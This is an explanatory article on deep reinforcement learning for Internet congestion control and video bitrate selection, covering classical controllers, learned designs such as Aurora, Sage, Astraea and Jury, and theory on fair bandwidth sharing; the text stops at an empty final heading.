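# Deep reinforcement learning in Internet congestion control and adaptive video streaming: promise and safety concerns

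## How senders and video players choose a rate, and what a learned policy replaces

Congestion control sets how fast each computer sends data over Internet links it shares with others. In adaptive video streaming, a player downloads a video in short pieces and picks a quality for each piece according to how well the connection is performing. For decades engineers wrote the rules for both decisions by hand. Since 2017 researchers have also trained neural networks to make them by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and adjusts itself to score higher. The method is called "deep" when a many-layered neural network chooses the actions. Its proponents hope it will perform better on networks too varied for any one fixed rule. The safety concern is that a trained neural network may behave badly in conditions absent from its training, and that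 in congestion control this would partly harm other people using the same link.

### What happens at a bottleneck link

Data crosses the Internet in packets of up to about 1,500 bytes. A flow is one connection's stream of packets from a sender to a receiver. The slowest link on its path, called the bottleneck link, limits how fast the flow can deliver data. When packets arrive faster than this link can forward them, the router in front of it queues the excess in a buffer. Each packet in the queue waits for those ahead of it, including packets from other flows. Once the buffer is full, the router discards new arrivals.

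The sender observes this only indirectly, through acknowledgements, the short messages the receiver sends to confirm what has arrived. The time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement is the round-trip time (RTT), which grows as the queue grows. A missing acknowledgement suggests a lost packet, and the rate at which acknowledgements arrive shows how fast the path is delivering packets.

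Suppose the bottleneck carries 100 megabits per second (Mbps) and a packet's round trip takes 40 milliseconds when no queue has formed (the base RTT). Multiplying the two gives the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), the amount of data in transit when the link is full and the queue is empty. Here it is 100 Mbps × 0.04 s = 4 megabits, or 500 kilobytes (KB), about 333 full-sized packets. If the buffer holds another 500 KB, a single flow on this path encounters the following conditions.

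| Data in transit | Delivery rate | Queue | RTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 KB | 50 Mbps | none | 40 ms |
| 500 KB | 100 Mbps | none | 40 ms |
| 750 KB | 100 Mbps | 250 KB | 60 ms |
| 1,000 KB | 100 Mbps | 500 KB (buffer full) | 80 ms |
| more | 100 Mbps | buffer overflows | 80 ms, with loss |

Past 500 KB in transit, the sender gains no throughput and everyone waits longer. Leonard Kleinrock showed in 1979 that one BDP in transit is the best operating point, both for a single connection and for the network as a whole. However, Cardwell, Cheng and colleagues (2016) recount in *BBR Congestion-Based Congestion Control* that Jeffrey Jaffe proved soon afterwards that no distributed algorithm can converge to that point, because the measurements are ambiguous. A longer RTT may come from a longer route, a slower bottleneck or a queue built by other traffic. A sender also has to overfill the path to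 find its capacity, and the resulting queue hides the base RTT. Any congestion controller, hand-written or learned, has to work from these same measurements.

### The collapse of 1986

Early Internet senders handled congestion badly. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports that in October 1986 throughput between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, two sites 400 yards apart, fell from 32 kilobits per second to 40 bits per second. Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels traced the problem to the software for TCP, the protocol that numbers, acknowledges and resends packets. A sender resends a packet when its acknowledgement is overdue. As load rises, round-trip times become longer and more erratic, and Jacobson expected them to vary by a factor of sixteen at 75% of capacity. The timer rule in the specification at the time could handle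 loads of at most 30%. Above that level, senders resent packets that were still waiting in a queue, and the duplicates made the queue longer. In one trace of a connection starting up, nearly every packet was sent at least twice and some data was sent five times, so the connection delivered only 7 kilobytes per second on a path that could have carried 20.

Jacobson based his remedy on what he called conservation of packets, the principle that a connection running steadily should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. The sender times new packets by the acknowledgements it receives, which return no faster than the bottleneck lets data through. In his design, a new connection starts with one packet in transit and doubles the amount every round trip ("slow start") instead of releasing a burst. The resend timer accounts for how much round-trip times vary, and the wait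 grows exponentially after each failure. The sender also keeps a congestion window, which limits how much unacknowledged data it may have in transit. It halves the window when a packet goes missing and otherwise enlarges it by about one packet per round trip. Under simple assumptions, this moves competing flows towards equal shares of capacity.

Jacobson chose packet loss as the scheme's signal of congestion. On most paths, fewer than 1% of packets were damaged in transit, so a lost packet almost certainly meant a full buffer somewhere. Every existing network provided this signal without modification. Dropped packets indicate that total demand is too high, but the router does not identify which senders are taking more than a fair share, and nothing in the mechanism forces any sender to slow down.

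### Cubic and BBR

Cubic, the default congestion controller in Linux, Windows and Apple systems, descends from Jacobson's design. In *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks*, Xu, Ha and colleagues specify that on a loss the sender records its current window as W_max and cuts the window to 0.7 of that size. The window then grows along the curve W(t) = C(t − K)³ + W_max, where t is the time in seconds since the cut, C is a constant set to 0.4, and K is the time at which the window returns to W_max. It grows quickly at first, slows near W_max, and speeds up again if no new loss follows, so that the sender can use capacity that other flows may have released. In the example above, a lone Cubic flow loses a packet with about 667 packets (1,000 KB) in transit, drops to 467 and takes roughly eight seconds to climb back. Even at its lowest it has 700 KB in transit, so the link stays full and the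 queue never empties. In a test on a slower link, Cardwell and colleagues observed much the same pattern, with Cubic cycling between 70 and 100 percent of the buffer every few seconds.

Random loss breaks the assumption behind this design. Wireless interference or a brief burst at a switch can destroy packets while the bottleneck is half idle, and Cubic still cuts its window. The problem has grown with link speeds. Jacobson estimated that his scheme could ignore damage until it reached about one packet per window, which meant a loss rate of 12% or more for the eight-packet windows of his day. With 333 packets in the window, the same threshold is 0.3%. Xu and colleagues calculate that Cubic needs an even lower loss rate, about 0.0014% or one packet in 70,000, to sustain 100 Mbps over a 100 ms path. Tests confirm the weakness, though not the exact figures. Cardwell and colleagues report that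 on a 100 Mbps, 100 ms link, Cubic's throughput fell tenfold at 0.1% random loss and stalled above 1%.

BBR, which Google developed and uses in its own services, relies on a model of the path. It is named for the two quantities it estimates, bottleneck bandwidth and round-trip propagation time. It takes the highest delivery rate over the last six to ten round trips as the bandwidth, and the lowest RTT over the last ten seconds as the base RTT. BBR paces its packets at the estimated bandwidth and aims to keep about one BDP in transit. To check whether capacity has risen, it regularly sends 25% faster for about one base RTT. If the delivery rate rises, BBR raises its bandwidth estimate. If only the RTT rises, it sends 25% slower for the next interval to drain the queue it created. On the example path, such a probe briefly adds 125 KB to the queue, or 10 ms of delay. If ten seconds pass without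 a lower RTT measurement, BBR cuts its traffic in transit to four packets for at least 200 ms so that the queue can drain and BBR can measure the base RTT.

The 2016 version of BBR did not use loss as its signal of congestion, and in the random-loss test it stayed near the best achievable rate up to 5% loss. *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026) describes a third version that also measures loss. While probing for bandwidth, this version treats loss above 2% in a round trip as a sign that it has put too much data in transit. Ignoring loss entirely works well for a flow that has a noisy link to itself, but it is hazardous on a shared link where the losses come from a full buffer.

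### Choosing the quality of a video

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks a few seconds long and stores every chunk at several qualities. Higher quality needs a higher bitrate, meaning more data per second of video. The player requests the chunks in order and holds them in a playback buffer until it shows them. It uses an adaptive bitrate (ABR) algorithm to pick the quality of the next chunk. A congestion controller still sets how fast the server sends packets, so the throughput that the player observes depends on both the controller and the network.

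The buffer obeys simple arithmetic. While a chunk downloads, the buffer drains by one second per second; when the chunk arrives, the buffer gains the chunk's length. Take four-second chunks available at 1, 3 or 6 Mbps, a buffer that currently holds 8 seconds, and a connection that delivers 2 Mbps:

- At 1 Mbps the chunk contains 4 megabits and arrives in 2 seconds. The buffer rises to 10 seconds.
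- At 3 Mbps the download takes 6 seconds, and the buffer falls to 6.
- At 6 Mbps it takes 12 seconds. The buffer runs dry after 8, and the viewer looks at a frozen picture for the remaining 4.

Such a pause is called rebuffering. A good algorithm avoids it while keeping the picture sharp and the quality steady. Researchers usually combine these aims in one score, the quality of experience (QoE).

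One classical approach chooses the bitrate from the buffer level alone. Below some level, say 5 seconds, the player takes the lowest bitrate, and above another, say 15 seconds, it takes the highest. In between, the maximum permitted bitrate rises linearly with the buffer level. With the numbers above, 8 seconds of buffer permit 2.5 Mbps, so the player picks the 1 Mbps version. The rule doesn't use forecasts, so forecast errors don't affect it. But the buffer is empty when playback starts, so the first chunks are low quality even on a fast connection. And if the throughput lies between two available bitrates, the buffer grows until the rule permits the higher one, then shrinks until it doesn't, so the video quality keeps switching.

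The other classical approach, model predictive control, predicts throughput and plans ahead. The player estimates throughput over the next few seconds, often as the harmonic mean of the last few downloads, which brief spikes affect little. It then considers the possible sequences of bitrates for, say, the next five chunks. With three bitrates, there are 3⁵ = 243 sequences. For each one, it calculates the buffer level after each chunk and adds up the expected QoE. It requests the first chunk of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again.

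The plan depends on the throughput forecast. If the player expects 4 Mbps and gets 2, a 6 Mbps chunk that should have taken 6 seconds to download takes 12, and the plan that looked safe produces the four-second freeze. A cautious variant divides each forecast by one plus the largest relative error it has made recently. After an error of 100%, it would reduce a 4 Mbps forecast to 2. This lowers video quality for a while after every large error, including errors that will not recur.

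### Reinforcement learning applied to these decisions

Engineers chose the constants in these rules, such as Cubic's 0.7, BBR's 25% probes, and the 5 and 15 seconds of buffer. *When Machine Learning Meets Congestion Control* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual case for replacing such rules. Data centres, Wi-Fi, mobile networks and satellite links differ widely, and each varies a lot over time, so a rule that works well in one setting may do poorly in another. A program that learns from experience might find a suitable response to each.

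Reinforcement learning describes the task as a loop. At each step the program receives an observation, takes an action, and gets a reward, the number that training tries to maximise. The mapping from observations to actions is the policy, and here a neural network plays that part. Typical choices for the two tasks look like this:

| | Congestion control | Bitrate selection |
|---|---|---|
| A step | one or a few round trips | one chunk |
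| Observation | recent delivery rate, RTT and loss | buffer level, recent throughput, sizes of the next chunk |
| Action | raise or lower the sending rate or congestion window | pick a quality |
| Reward | throughput, minus penalties for delay and loss | QoE of the chunk |

An action can affect rewards at later steps. A sender that speeds up may gain throughput at once but build a queue that adds delay later, and a player that downloads a large chunk gets better quality now but may freeze three chunks later. Training therefore aims to maximize a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for 35% of its value, and with γ = 0.99, it counts for 90%. A low γ produces a policy that favors immediate rewards, while a high γ makes it harder to tell which of many earlier actions led to a good result.

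Training usually begins with a neural network whose choices are close to random. The training program runs many sessions, tries various actions, and compares the rewards that follow each action with a learned estimate for that situation. It then adjusts the network's weights to make actions that beat the estimate more likely, and repeats. Learning a good policy can take millions of steps, and early policies perform terribly, so researchers train mostly in simulation, where sessions run far faster than real time and no viewer or neighbouring flow is harmed. Many simulators replay traces, which are recordings of how a connection's capacity varied over time. A replayed trace stays the same whatever the policy does, whereas other senders on a real link slow down or speed up in response.

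The reward has to be designed as carefully as the simulator. In the bottleneck example, a flow delivers 100 Mbps whether it has 500 KB or 1,000 KB in transit, so without a penalty for delay, training gives the policy no reason to leave the buffer empty. If two flows share the link, a policy whose reward counts only its own throughput, delay and loss scores higher at 80 Mbps than at 50 Mbps when delay and loss are the same. To make the policy leave capacity for the other flow, designers have to add something else, such as another term in the reward or training sessions with competing flows.

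A learned policy usually replaces only the choice of rate. Acknowledgements, resending and the division of video into chunks remain. Computation time also limits what the policy can do. Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that learned controllers in real network stacks often took too long to decide, on the order of 100 ms, or two and a half base RTTs on the example path. Smaller neural networks and less frequent decisions ease this problem.

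Researchers freeze most of the policies they build for these tasks after training, which means the weights no longer change, although the policy still responds to each new observation. Engineers can then test a fixed function before they release it, and the policy does not run random experiments on users' connections. But its weights cannot adapt when it meets a link faster than any in its training, or a competing algorithm that was absent from training. Researchers call such a difference between training and use distribution shift. Hand-written rules can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, as Cubic does under random loss, but with those rules an engineer can identify the assumption that failed.

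### Who bears the cost of a bad decision

When a learned ABR algorithm chooses badly, it mainly affects the person watching, whose video freezes or looks worse than it had to. Other people on the link notice little, because the underlying congestion controller still governs how the video's packets compete with theirs. A faulty policy in a popular player could annoy millions of viewers, each through decisions about their own session.

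A sender that chooses a bad rate can harm every flow that shares its queue. If a learned controller keeps an unnecessary 500 KB in the buffer of the example link, every packet waits an extra 40 ms, including those of a video call that uses almost no bandwidth. If the controller keeps sending fast enough to overflow the buffer, competing Cubic flows lose packets, cut their windows and give up their share of the bandwidth to it. Cardwell and colleagues describe mobile networks with very large buffers in which one bulk download, such as an automatic app update, fills the queue so much that the phone cannot open any new connection until the queue empties, because the reply to its opening packet arrives after a fixed time limit.

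Harm from a congestion controller is also harder for its operator to detect than harm from a bitrate policy. A company that tries a new bitrate policy can count the freezes in its own viewers' sessions, but one that tries a new congestion controller has no measurements from a stranger's call on the same link. The controller can therefore look like an improvement in the company's data while it makes the network worse for others.

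## Learned congestion control in its designers' own tests

Researchers automated the design of congestion controllers before they tried deep reinforcement learning. In *TCP ex Machina*, Winstein and Balakrishnan (2013) presented Remy, a program that designs a controller in advance. An engineer gives Remy a goal and a description of the expected network, including the range of link speeds and the number of competing connections. Remy computes a near-optimal rule under those assumptions, but the rule may perform poorly on networks that do not fit them. Performance-oriented Congestion Control (PCC, 2015) needs no description of the network. A PCC sender tries rates slightly above and below its current one, scores the results with a fixed formula and moves towards the rate that scored higher. It does not learn how networks usually behave, so it cannot draw on experience from other connections.

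Two members of the PCC team, Brighten Godfrey and Michael Schapira, later helped build Aurora, a controller that uses a neural network trained in simulation to set the sending rate. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019) presented it in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*. Most later designs borrow parts of Aurora and try to fix its weaknesses.

### How Aurora works

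Aurora divides time into short stretches called monitor intervals. The sender fixes its rate at the start of an interval and holds it until the end. From the acknowledgements for that interval's packets, it calculates three numbers:

- The latency gradient is the speed at which latency is changing. If a lone sender transmits 10% faster than the bottleneck can forward, latency grows by 0.1 seconds per second, so the gradient is 0.1.
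- The latency ratio is the interval's average latency divided by the lowest average in any interval of the connection so far. With a base RTT of 40 ms and a queue that adds 20 ms, it is 1.5.
- The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged. It is 1 without loss and about 1.05 when 5% of packets disappear.

None of these numbers includes the link's speed or its delay in milliseconds. Jay and colleagues left out absolute values because they differ between connections even when the right decision is the same. An RTT of 60 ms may mean a half-full buffer on one path and an empty one on another, whereas a latency ratio of 1.5 indicates a queue on both. The designers hoped that a policy trained on a few kinds of link would then work on others.

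The neural network takes these three numbers for the last several intervals and outputs one number, a. If a is zero or positive, the sender multiplies its rate by 1 + 0.025a. If a is negative, it divides the rate by 1 − 0.025a. An output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5%, and an output of −1 immediately afterwards restores it. The small factor dampens oscillation but makes Aurora slow to adjust its rate. At a constant output of 1, the rate takes about 28 intervals to double, while slow start doubles the window every round trip.

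The network is tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units and about 1,500 weights when the input is ten intervals of history. Linear models, which have no hidden layers, did much worse. With one interval of history, training did not reach a comparable policy in the episodes allowed, but two intervals eventually did about as well as ten. The discount factor γ mattered more. Training produced a good policy quickly with γ = 0.99 and slowly with γ = 0.5. With γ = 0, which counts only the immediate reward, it produced no useful policy.

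The reward for each interval is

10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss,

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds, and loss as the proportion of packets sent but not acknowledged. Ten more packets per second earn 100 points, the same as removing 100 ms of latency or 5 percentage points of loss. Jay and colleagues chose these weights to balance throughput against latency on the slow links they used for training.

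They trained the network with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The simulator was a few hundred lines of Python. Each session had one sender and no competing flows, on a link whose properties the program chose at random and then held fixed. The sender started at 30% to 150% of the link's capacity.

### Aurora's results

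Jay and colleagues tested Aurora in Mininet, an emulator that sends real packets over virtual links. They compared it with Cubic and with PCC Vivace, the 2018 version of PCC, running one sender over one link for two minutes per test. The standard link had a capacity of 30 Mbps, 30 ms of latency, a 1,000-packet queue and no random loss. They varied one of these properties at a time, going beyond the range used in training.

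| Property | Training | Tests | Reported result for Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | 1.2–6 Mbps | 1–128 Mbps | Nearly full use of the link, with latency far below Cubic's |
| Latency | 50–500 ms | 1–512 ms | Poor at 1 ms |
| Queue size | 2–2,981 packets | 1–10,000 packets | Throughput similar to PCC Vivace's and well above Cubic's |
| Random loss | 0–5% | 0–8% | Near capacity at higher loss rates than Cubic or PCC Vivace could handle |

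The bandwidth result is the best evidence for leaving out absolute values, because the policy still worked at more than twenty times the highest speed in its training. The loss result fits the designers' explanation. Random loss stays the same whatever the sender does, while loss from a full buffer rises when the sender speeds up, so a policy with a record of recent intervals can respond differently to the two.

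The failure at 1 ms shows a limit of this approach. Processing real packets in the emulator adds about 1 ms of noise, which the simulator did not include. On a 1 ms path, that noise can double the latency ratio, which in training happened only when a queue had formed.

Jay and colleagues also tested a link whose capacity changed every five seconds to a random value between 16 and 32 Mbps. Aurora nearly matched BBR's throughput with much lower latency, and did better than PCC Vivace on both measures. Compared with Copa, a hand-written controller that reacts to delay, Aurora had 4.2% more throughput and 16% more latency, which would help a large download a little but hurt a video call.

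Aurora's designers expected it to behave unfairly in some situations and did not know whether it would coexist well with existing TCP senders. They added that training it against TCP might make matters worse, because the policy could learn to cause packet loss so that competing TCP senders back off.

### Keeping the hand-written rules

One response was to keep a hand-written controller in the design. Orca, which Soheil Abbasloo, Chen-Yu Yen and H. Jonathan Chao published in 2020, runs Cubic and adds a learned policy that adjusts the congestion window every 20 ms by default. Between adjustments, Cubic still enlarges the window and cuts it after a loss. In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) attribute Orca's promise of fairness to these cuts and to a reward based on "power", which measures throughput relative to delay. On his University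 of Toronto page, Abbasloo calls Orca the first pragmatic learned design to outperform the best hand-written controllers.

Designers of later systems doubted that Orca's learned policy and Cubic work well together. Tian, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury* that the policy can undo the rate cuts that Cubic's fairness depends on, and that Cubic's own rate changes disturb the policy. Orca also inherits Cubic's weakness under random loss. When Tian and colleagues ran several Orca flows over a 350 Mbps link with a 150 ms RTT and 0.2% loss, the flows left capacity unused and divided the rest unevenly.

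Orca's three designers then built Sage, which uses hand-written controllers only as training material. Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023) describe it in *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*. They ran 13 controllers from the Linux kernel, including Cubic and a second version of BBR, in more than 1,000 emulated environments. They recorded over 60 million data points, each with 69 network statistics, the change in the congestion window and a reward. They then used offline reinforcement learning to train a neural network on these recordings without sending any more packets.

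Sage has two rewards. For recordings of a lone flow, the reward is a form of power with a penalty for loss. For recordings in which the controller competed with Cubic, it is e^(−8(x−1)²), where x is the flow's delivery rate divided by its fair share. This second reward peaks at 1 when the flow gets its fair share, so a controller gains nothing by taking more than that from Cubic. It falls to about 0.14 at half or one and a half times the fair share, and to almost zero when the flow takes double or gets nothing.

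Yen and colleagues wanted their network to outperform the recorded controllers, so they did not simply train it to copy them. Their algorithm estimates how much each recorded action improved later rewards compared with the alternatives, and gives the better actions more weight. It discourages actions unlike any in the recordings, because its estimates for those are unreliable. The recorded controllers' bad decisions are also useful as examples of what to avoid.

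The team counted a controller as a winner in a scenario if its score came within 10% of the best. The score was throughput squared divided by delay for a lone flow, and distance from the fair share for a flow competing with Cubic. No hand-written controller did well on both. Vegas, which reacts to delay, won in 39% of the lone-flow scenarios but in only 0.6% of those against Cubic, while Cubic itself won in 17% and 67%. After a week of training on a single graphics processor, Sage won more lone-flow scenarios than any of the 13 controllers it learned from. It also shared bandwidth with Cubic at least as well as NewReno, a close descendant of Jacobson's original scheme.

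Those scores came from the same environments as the recordings, so they don't show how Sage performs in unfamiliar conditions. To test that, Yen and colleagues sent traffic between servers in 16 US cities and 13 places abroad, and replayed 23 recordings of mobile links. On the mobile links, Sage had about half the average delay of the second version of BBR, and between continents it used about 20% more of the available capacity. Its throughput between continents was 1.4 times Orca's at a similar delay. Yen and colleagues call for larger field tests before anyone draws firm conclusions.

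The choice of score affects such rankings. In the test on the varying link, Copa scores slightly higher than Aurora on throughput squared divided by delay, although Aurora had higher throughput.

### Training for fairness

Sage learned about sharing bandwidth from recordings, in which other flows could not react to its actions. Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, trained several live flows together instead. They first ran Aurora with several flows on an 80 Mbps link with a 60 ms RTT and a buffer of eight BDPs. One flow kept the others from getting any bandwidth. They attributed this to a training method that rewards each flow for its own performance and does not reward equal shares.

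In their controller, Astraea, two to five flows run the same policy over one emulated link during training, and all receive the same reward. The reward rises with total throughput as a share of capacity. It falls with latency beyond a small tolerated queue, with loss, with unequal throughput between flows, and with swings in each flow's throughput over time. Salma Emara and colleagues at the University of Toronto had already trained several agents together for fairness in Pareto, which they published in 2022.

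The fairness penalty is the standard deviation of the flows' average throughputs, scaled by their total. Researchers more often report Jain's index, which is 1 when all flows get equal throughput and falls to 1/n when one of n flows takes everything. Liao and colleagues avoided it in training because it changes little when inequality is moderate. If two flows split 100 Mbps into 60 and 40, the index is still 0.96, so the policy would gain little reward from a more equal split.

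During training, Astraea also uses information that no real sender has. A second neural network, the critic, predicts future rewards from the link's capacity, the buffer size, the number of flows and the throughput of the fastest and slowest flows, and these predictions guide changes to the policy. The policy itself receives only measurements of its own flow, so it can run on an ordinary computer after training.

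Liao and colleagues examined the trained policy and found a plausible mechanism for its fairness. Flows that share a bottleneck have the same queueing delay, and at a given delay the policy enlarges the windows of low-throughput flows and shrinks those of high-throughput ones. This shifts bandwidth from larger flows to smaller ones until they are equal.

Astraea achieved strong results in its designers' tests. Three Astraea flows that started 40 seconds apart on a 100 Mbps link reached an average Jain's fairness index of 0.991. After a flow arrived or left, Astraea took 0.4 seconds on average to come within 10% of the fair rate, compared with 1.5 seconds for Orca and 3.4 for PCC Vivace. The index stayed above 0.95 with two to eight flows on links of 20 to 200 Mbps and RTTs of 30 to 200 ms, a somewhat wider range than in training. When competing with Cubic flows, Aurora and BBR took 10 to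 60 times as much throughput as Cubic, while Astraea stayed much closer to an even split. On an intercontinental path, a single Astraea flow averaged 732 Mbps, compared with 236 Mbps for a single Orca flow.

A year later, Tian and colleagues, including several members of the same team, tested this fairness on faster links. They trained Astraea on links of up to 100 Mbps. Three flows shared a 100 Mbps link almost equally but divided a 350 Mbps link very unevenly. Unlike Aurora, Astraea has absolute inputs, such as the flow's highest throughput so far, and a fast link produces values that never occurred in training.

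Removing the throughput inputs was the obvious fix, but when Tian and colleagues did this and retrained Astraea, the flows could hardly converge even under training conditions. To even out the shares, a large flow has to slow down at the same delay and loss at which a small flow speeds up. Without throughput information, the policy cannot distinguish large flows from small ones.

Their new controller, Jury, takes the task of sharing away from the neural network. The network receives only the changes in RTT and loss from one interval to the next, which should be the same for every flow at the bottleneck. Its output is a range of possible decisions with midpoint μ and radius δ. A hand-written formula then picks the decision within that range:

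a = μ + (1 − 2s)δ,

where s is the flow's estimated share of the link's capacity. The sender applies a to its congestion window much as Aurora applies it to the rate, with the same factor of 0.025.

The sender estimates s, its share of the link, from how its throughput responds to small changes in its sending rate. When flows fill a link, each gets throughput in proportion to its sending rate. If a flow multiplies its rate by r while the others hold theirs, its throughput grows by a factor of g = r / (1 + (r − 1)s), so s = (r − g) / (g(r − 1)). A flow with 20% of the link that sends 10% faster gains 7.8% in throughput, whereas one with 80% gains only 1.9%, because most of the packets it competes with are its own. If the network outputs μ = 0 and δ = 0.5 for both, the small flow gets a = 0.3 and enlarges its window by about 0.75%, while the large flow gets a = −0.3 and shrinks its window by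 the same proportion. At equal shares, neither window changes. On a half-empty link, throughput grows as fast as the sending rate, so the estimate of s is zero and the flow speeds up.

Real measurements are noisy, so Jury averages them over time. When the chosen a is close to zero, the sender often replaces it at random with 1 or −1 to produce a clearer response. Jury therefore keeps running small random experiments on the connection it controls, even after training.

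Tian and colleagues retrained all the learned controllers on links of 20 to 100 Mbps with RTTs of 10 to 60 ms, alongside varying numbers of other flows. They then ran three flows of each controller on links of up to 400 Mbps. Jury had the highest average Jain's index at 0.94, and only 5% of its results fell below 0.82. Orca averaged 0.91, so the gap was smaller than the criticism of Orca's design would suggest. Jury's advantage was larger when a single flow ran far outside the training range. With long delays, Orca used less than 20% of the link, while Jury kept utilisation high. Jury took 4.5 ms on average to make a decision and used about 10% of a processor, compared with 1.3% for Cubic.

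Jury's designers say they can guarantee convergence to equal shares of bandwidth only among flows that all run Jury. In their tests against Cubic, Jury took less than an equal share, but they do not claim that it would do so on other networks.

### What a lone flow cannot show

Aurora's designers reported nearly full use of the link at every bandwidth they tried, while Liao and colleagues found that Aurora starved other flows. Both findings can be true of the same policy, because a sender that never yields can look identical to one that yields readily when no other flow is competing for the link. Mazilu and colleagues point out that the published tests of Aurora and Orca sent a single flow over a single path. In such a test, the window soon settles at a value that the policy treats as best and hardly changes after that. The test measures how well the controller finds spare capacity, but not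 how much packet loss or queueing delay it causes for other flows.

Tests over the real Internet use realistic paths, but the experimenters seldom know what other traffic shares them. Mazilu and colleagues could not tell whether the Orca flow met any congestion in its designers' Internet tests. Similarly, Astraea reached 732 Mbps against Orca's 236, but the measurements cover only the test flow's throughput and delay, so they do not show whether the extra 496 Mbps used idle capacity or displaced other people's traffic.

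The choice of test conditions also affects the results. According to Mazilu and colleagues, Orca's designers tried several BDPs when they measured queueing delay but only one when they measured friendliness to TCP. Mazilu and colleagues also found that the code released with Astraea configures emulated links for fair queueing, in which the router keeps a separate queue for each flow and serves the queues in turn. This evens out the flows' shares of bandwidth whatever the senders do. If Liao and colleagues used this setting in their published experiments, part of Astraea's fairness came from the router. When Mazilu and colleagues retested Astraea, they rated its fairness as very good but not exceptional.

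A controller's results against rival traffic can depend on who trained it. Sage, Astraea and Jury all competed with Cubic in their designers' tests, but Aurora did not. Liao and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both later tested Aurora against Cubic on a 100 Mbps link with a buffer of one BDP. Aurora took at least ten times as much throughput as Cubic in the first team's tests, but less than Cubic in the second's. The two teams tested different policies under the same name. Tian and colleagues had retrained theirs with Cubic flows present, which probably explains the difference.

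## What theory says about senders that share a link

A proof about how flows divide a link can cover every link that meets its assumptions, including links nobody has tested. Theorists have worked out when hand-written controllers share a link equally, and much of their reasoning also applies to learned controllers.

### Why Jacobson's rule evens out the shares

Jacobson's rule, a fixed increase each round trip and a halving after a loss, is known as additive increase, multiplicative decrease (AIMD). Suppose two such flows fill a 100 Mbps link, one at 80 Mbps and the other at 20. After a loss, both halve their rates, to 40 and 10. That leaves 50 Mbps free, so each adds 25 before the link is full again, reaching 65 and 35. Another round brings them to 57.5 and 42.5. Each round halves the gap between the flows, because halving both rates halves the gap and adding the same amount to both leaves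 it unchanged. The gap falls from 60 to 30 to 15 Mbps, and after ten rounds it is below 0.1.

Other simple rules do not lead to equal shares. If the flows subtract a fixed amount instead of halving, the gap stays at 60 Mbps, and if they multiply their rates for both increases and decreases, the ratio stays at four to one. Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, proved the general result for all linear rules, in which a sender replaces its rate x with a + bx. When senders know neither the link's capacity nor the number of competitors, the decrease must be purely multiplicative and the increase must include an additive part. A purely additive increase reaches equal shares fastest.

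The proof assumes that a single bottleneck sends every user the same one-bit signal, "overloaded" or "underloaded", and that all users react before the next signal arrives. On the Internet the usual signal is packet loss, which may affect only some flows. If two flows have shares of 80 and 20 and only the smaller one loses a packet, it halves its rate to 10. Both flows then add 5, and the shares move further apart, to 85 and 15. Gorinsky and Vin (2002) wrote in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms* that the assumption of uniform feedback is well known to be unrealistic.

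The flows also need equal round-trip times to converge to equal rates. A flow with half the RTT enlarges its window twice as often and sends each window in half the time, so its rate climbs four times as fast. If that flow has 80 Mbps and the other has 20, they halve their rates to 40 and 10, then gain 40 and 10, which returns them to 80 and 20. Chiu and Jain acknowledged that they could not guarantee convergence when feedback delays differ drastically between users.

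### What PCC's designers proved

PCC, the controller that tries rates slightly above and below its current one, multiplies its rate both to raise it and to lower it. Two PCC flows do not stay at their starting ratio, though, because the argument above applies to senders that react in the same way to a common signal. Each PCC sender compares its own scores at the two rates, so a large flow can reach a different decision from a small one.

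Dong, Li and colleagues (2014), in *PCC*, analysed the first version, later called Allegro. A sender with rate x that loses a fraction L of its packets gets the score

x(1 − L) × S − xL, where S = 1 / (1 + e^(α(L − 0.05))).

The first term is throughput multiplied by a cut-off factor S, and the second is a penalty for lost packets. With α = 100, S is close to 1 when loss is well below 5% and falls towards zero above that. Without the cut-off, the loss rate would approach 50% as the number of senders grew.

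For example, two senders might fill a 100 Mbps link, one sending at 90 Mbps and the other at 10. If the large sender raises its rate by 1%, the link overflows slightly and the sender's score is about 87.8. If it lowers its rate by 1%, its score is 88.5, so it slows down. The small sender scores about 10.0 at the higher rate and 9.8 at the lower one, so it speeds up. A 1% increase by the large sender causes about nine times as much loss as a 1% increase by the small one, and the penalty for that loss applies to nine times as many packets.

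Dong and colleagues proved that, for a large enough α, there is exactly one stable set of rates, in which all senders have equal rates and loss stays below 5%. They also proved that senders following a simplified version of the algorithm get close to these rates. With steps of 1%, every sender ends up within about 2% of the equal share.

These results assume a single link of constant capacity and senders that all run PCC with the same score. Loss comes only from overload and affects every sender at the same rate. The senders update at the same moment, and each compares its two scores as if no other sender were changing. Dong and colleagues considered this simplification reasonable and expected that senders would not need to update simultaneously. The theorems do not cover competition with TCP or random loss on one sender's path.

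*Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan, 2022) reports a similar result for PCC Vivace, whose designers showed that on an ideal link it converges to equal shares, full use of the link and an empty queue.

Jay and colleagues say PCC's online learning provides a second kind of guarantee, called no regret. Regret is how much more a sender would have scored by always using the best single rate, chosen with hindsight. With a no-regret method, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero even in the worst case. This guarantee doesn't protect other flows, because a sender may have no regret even when it takes 80% of a link from its neighbours.

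### What Aurora's reward favours

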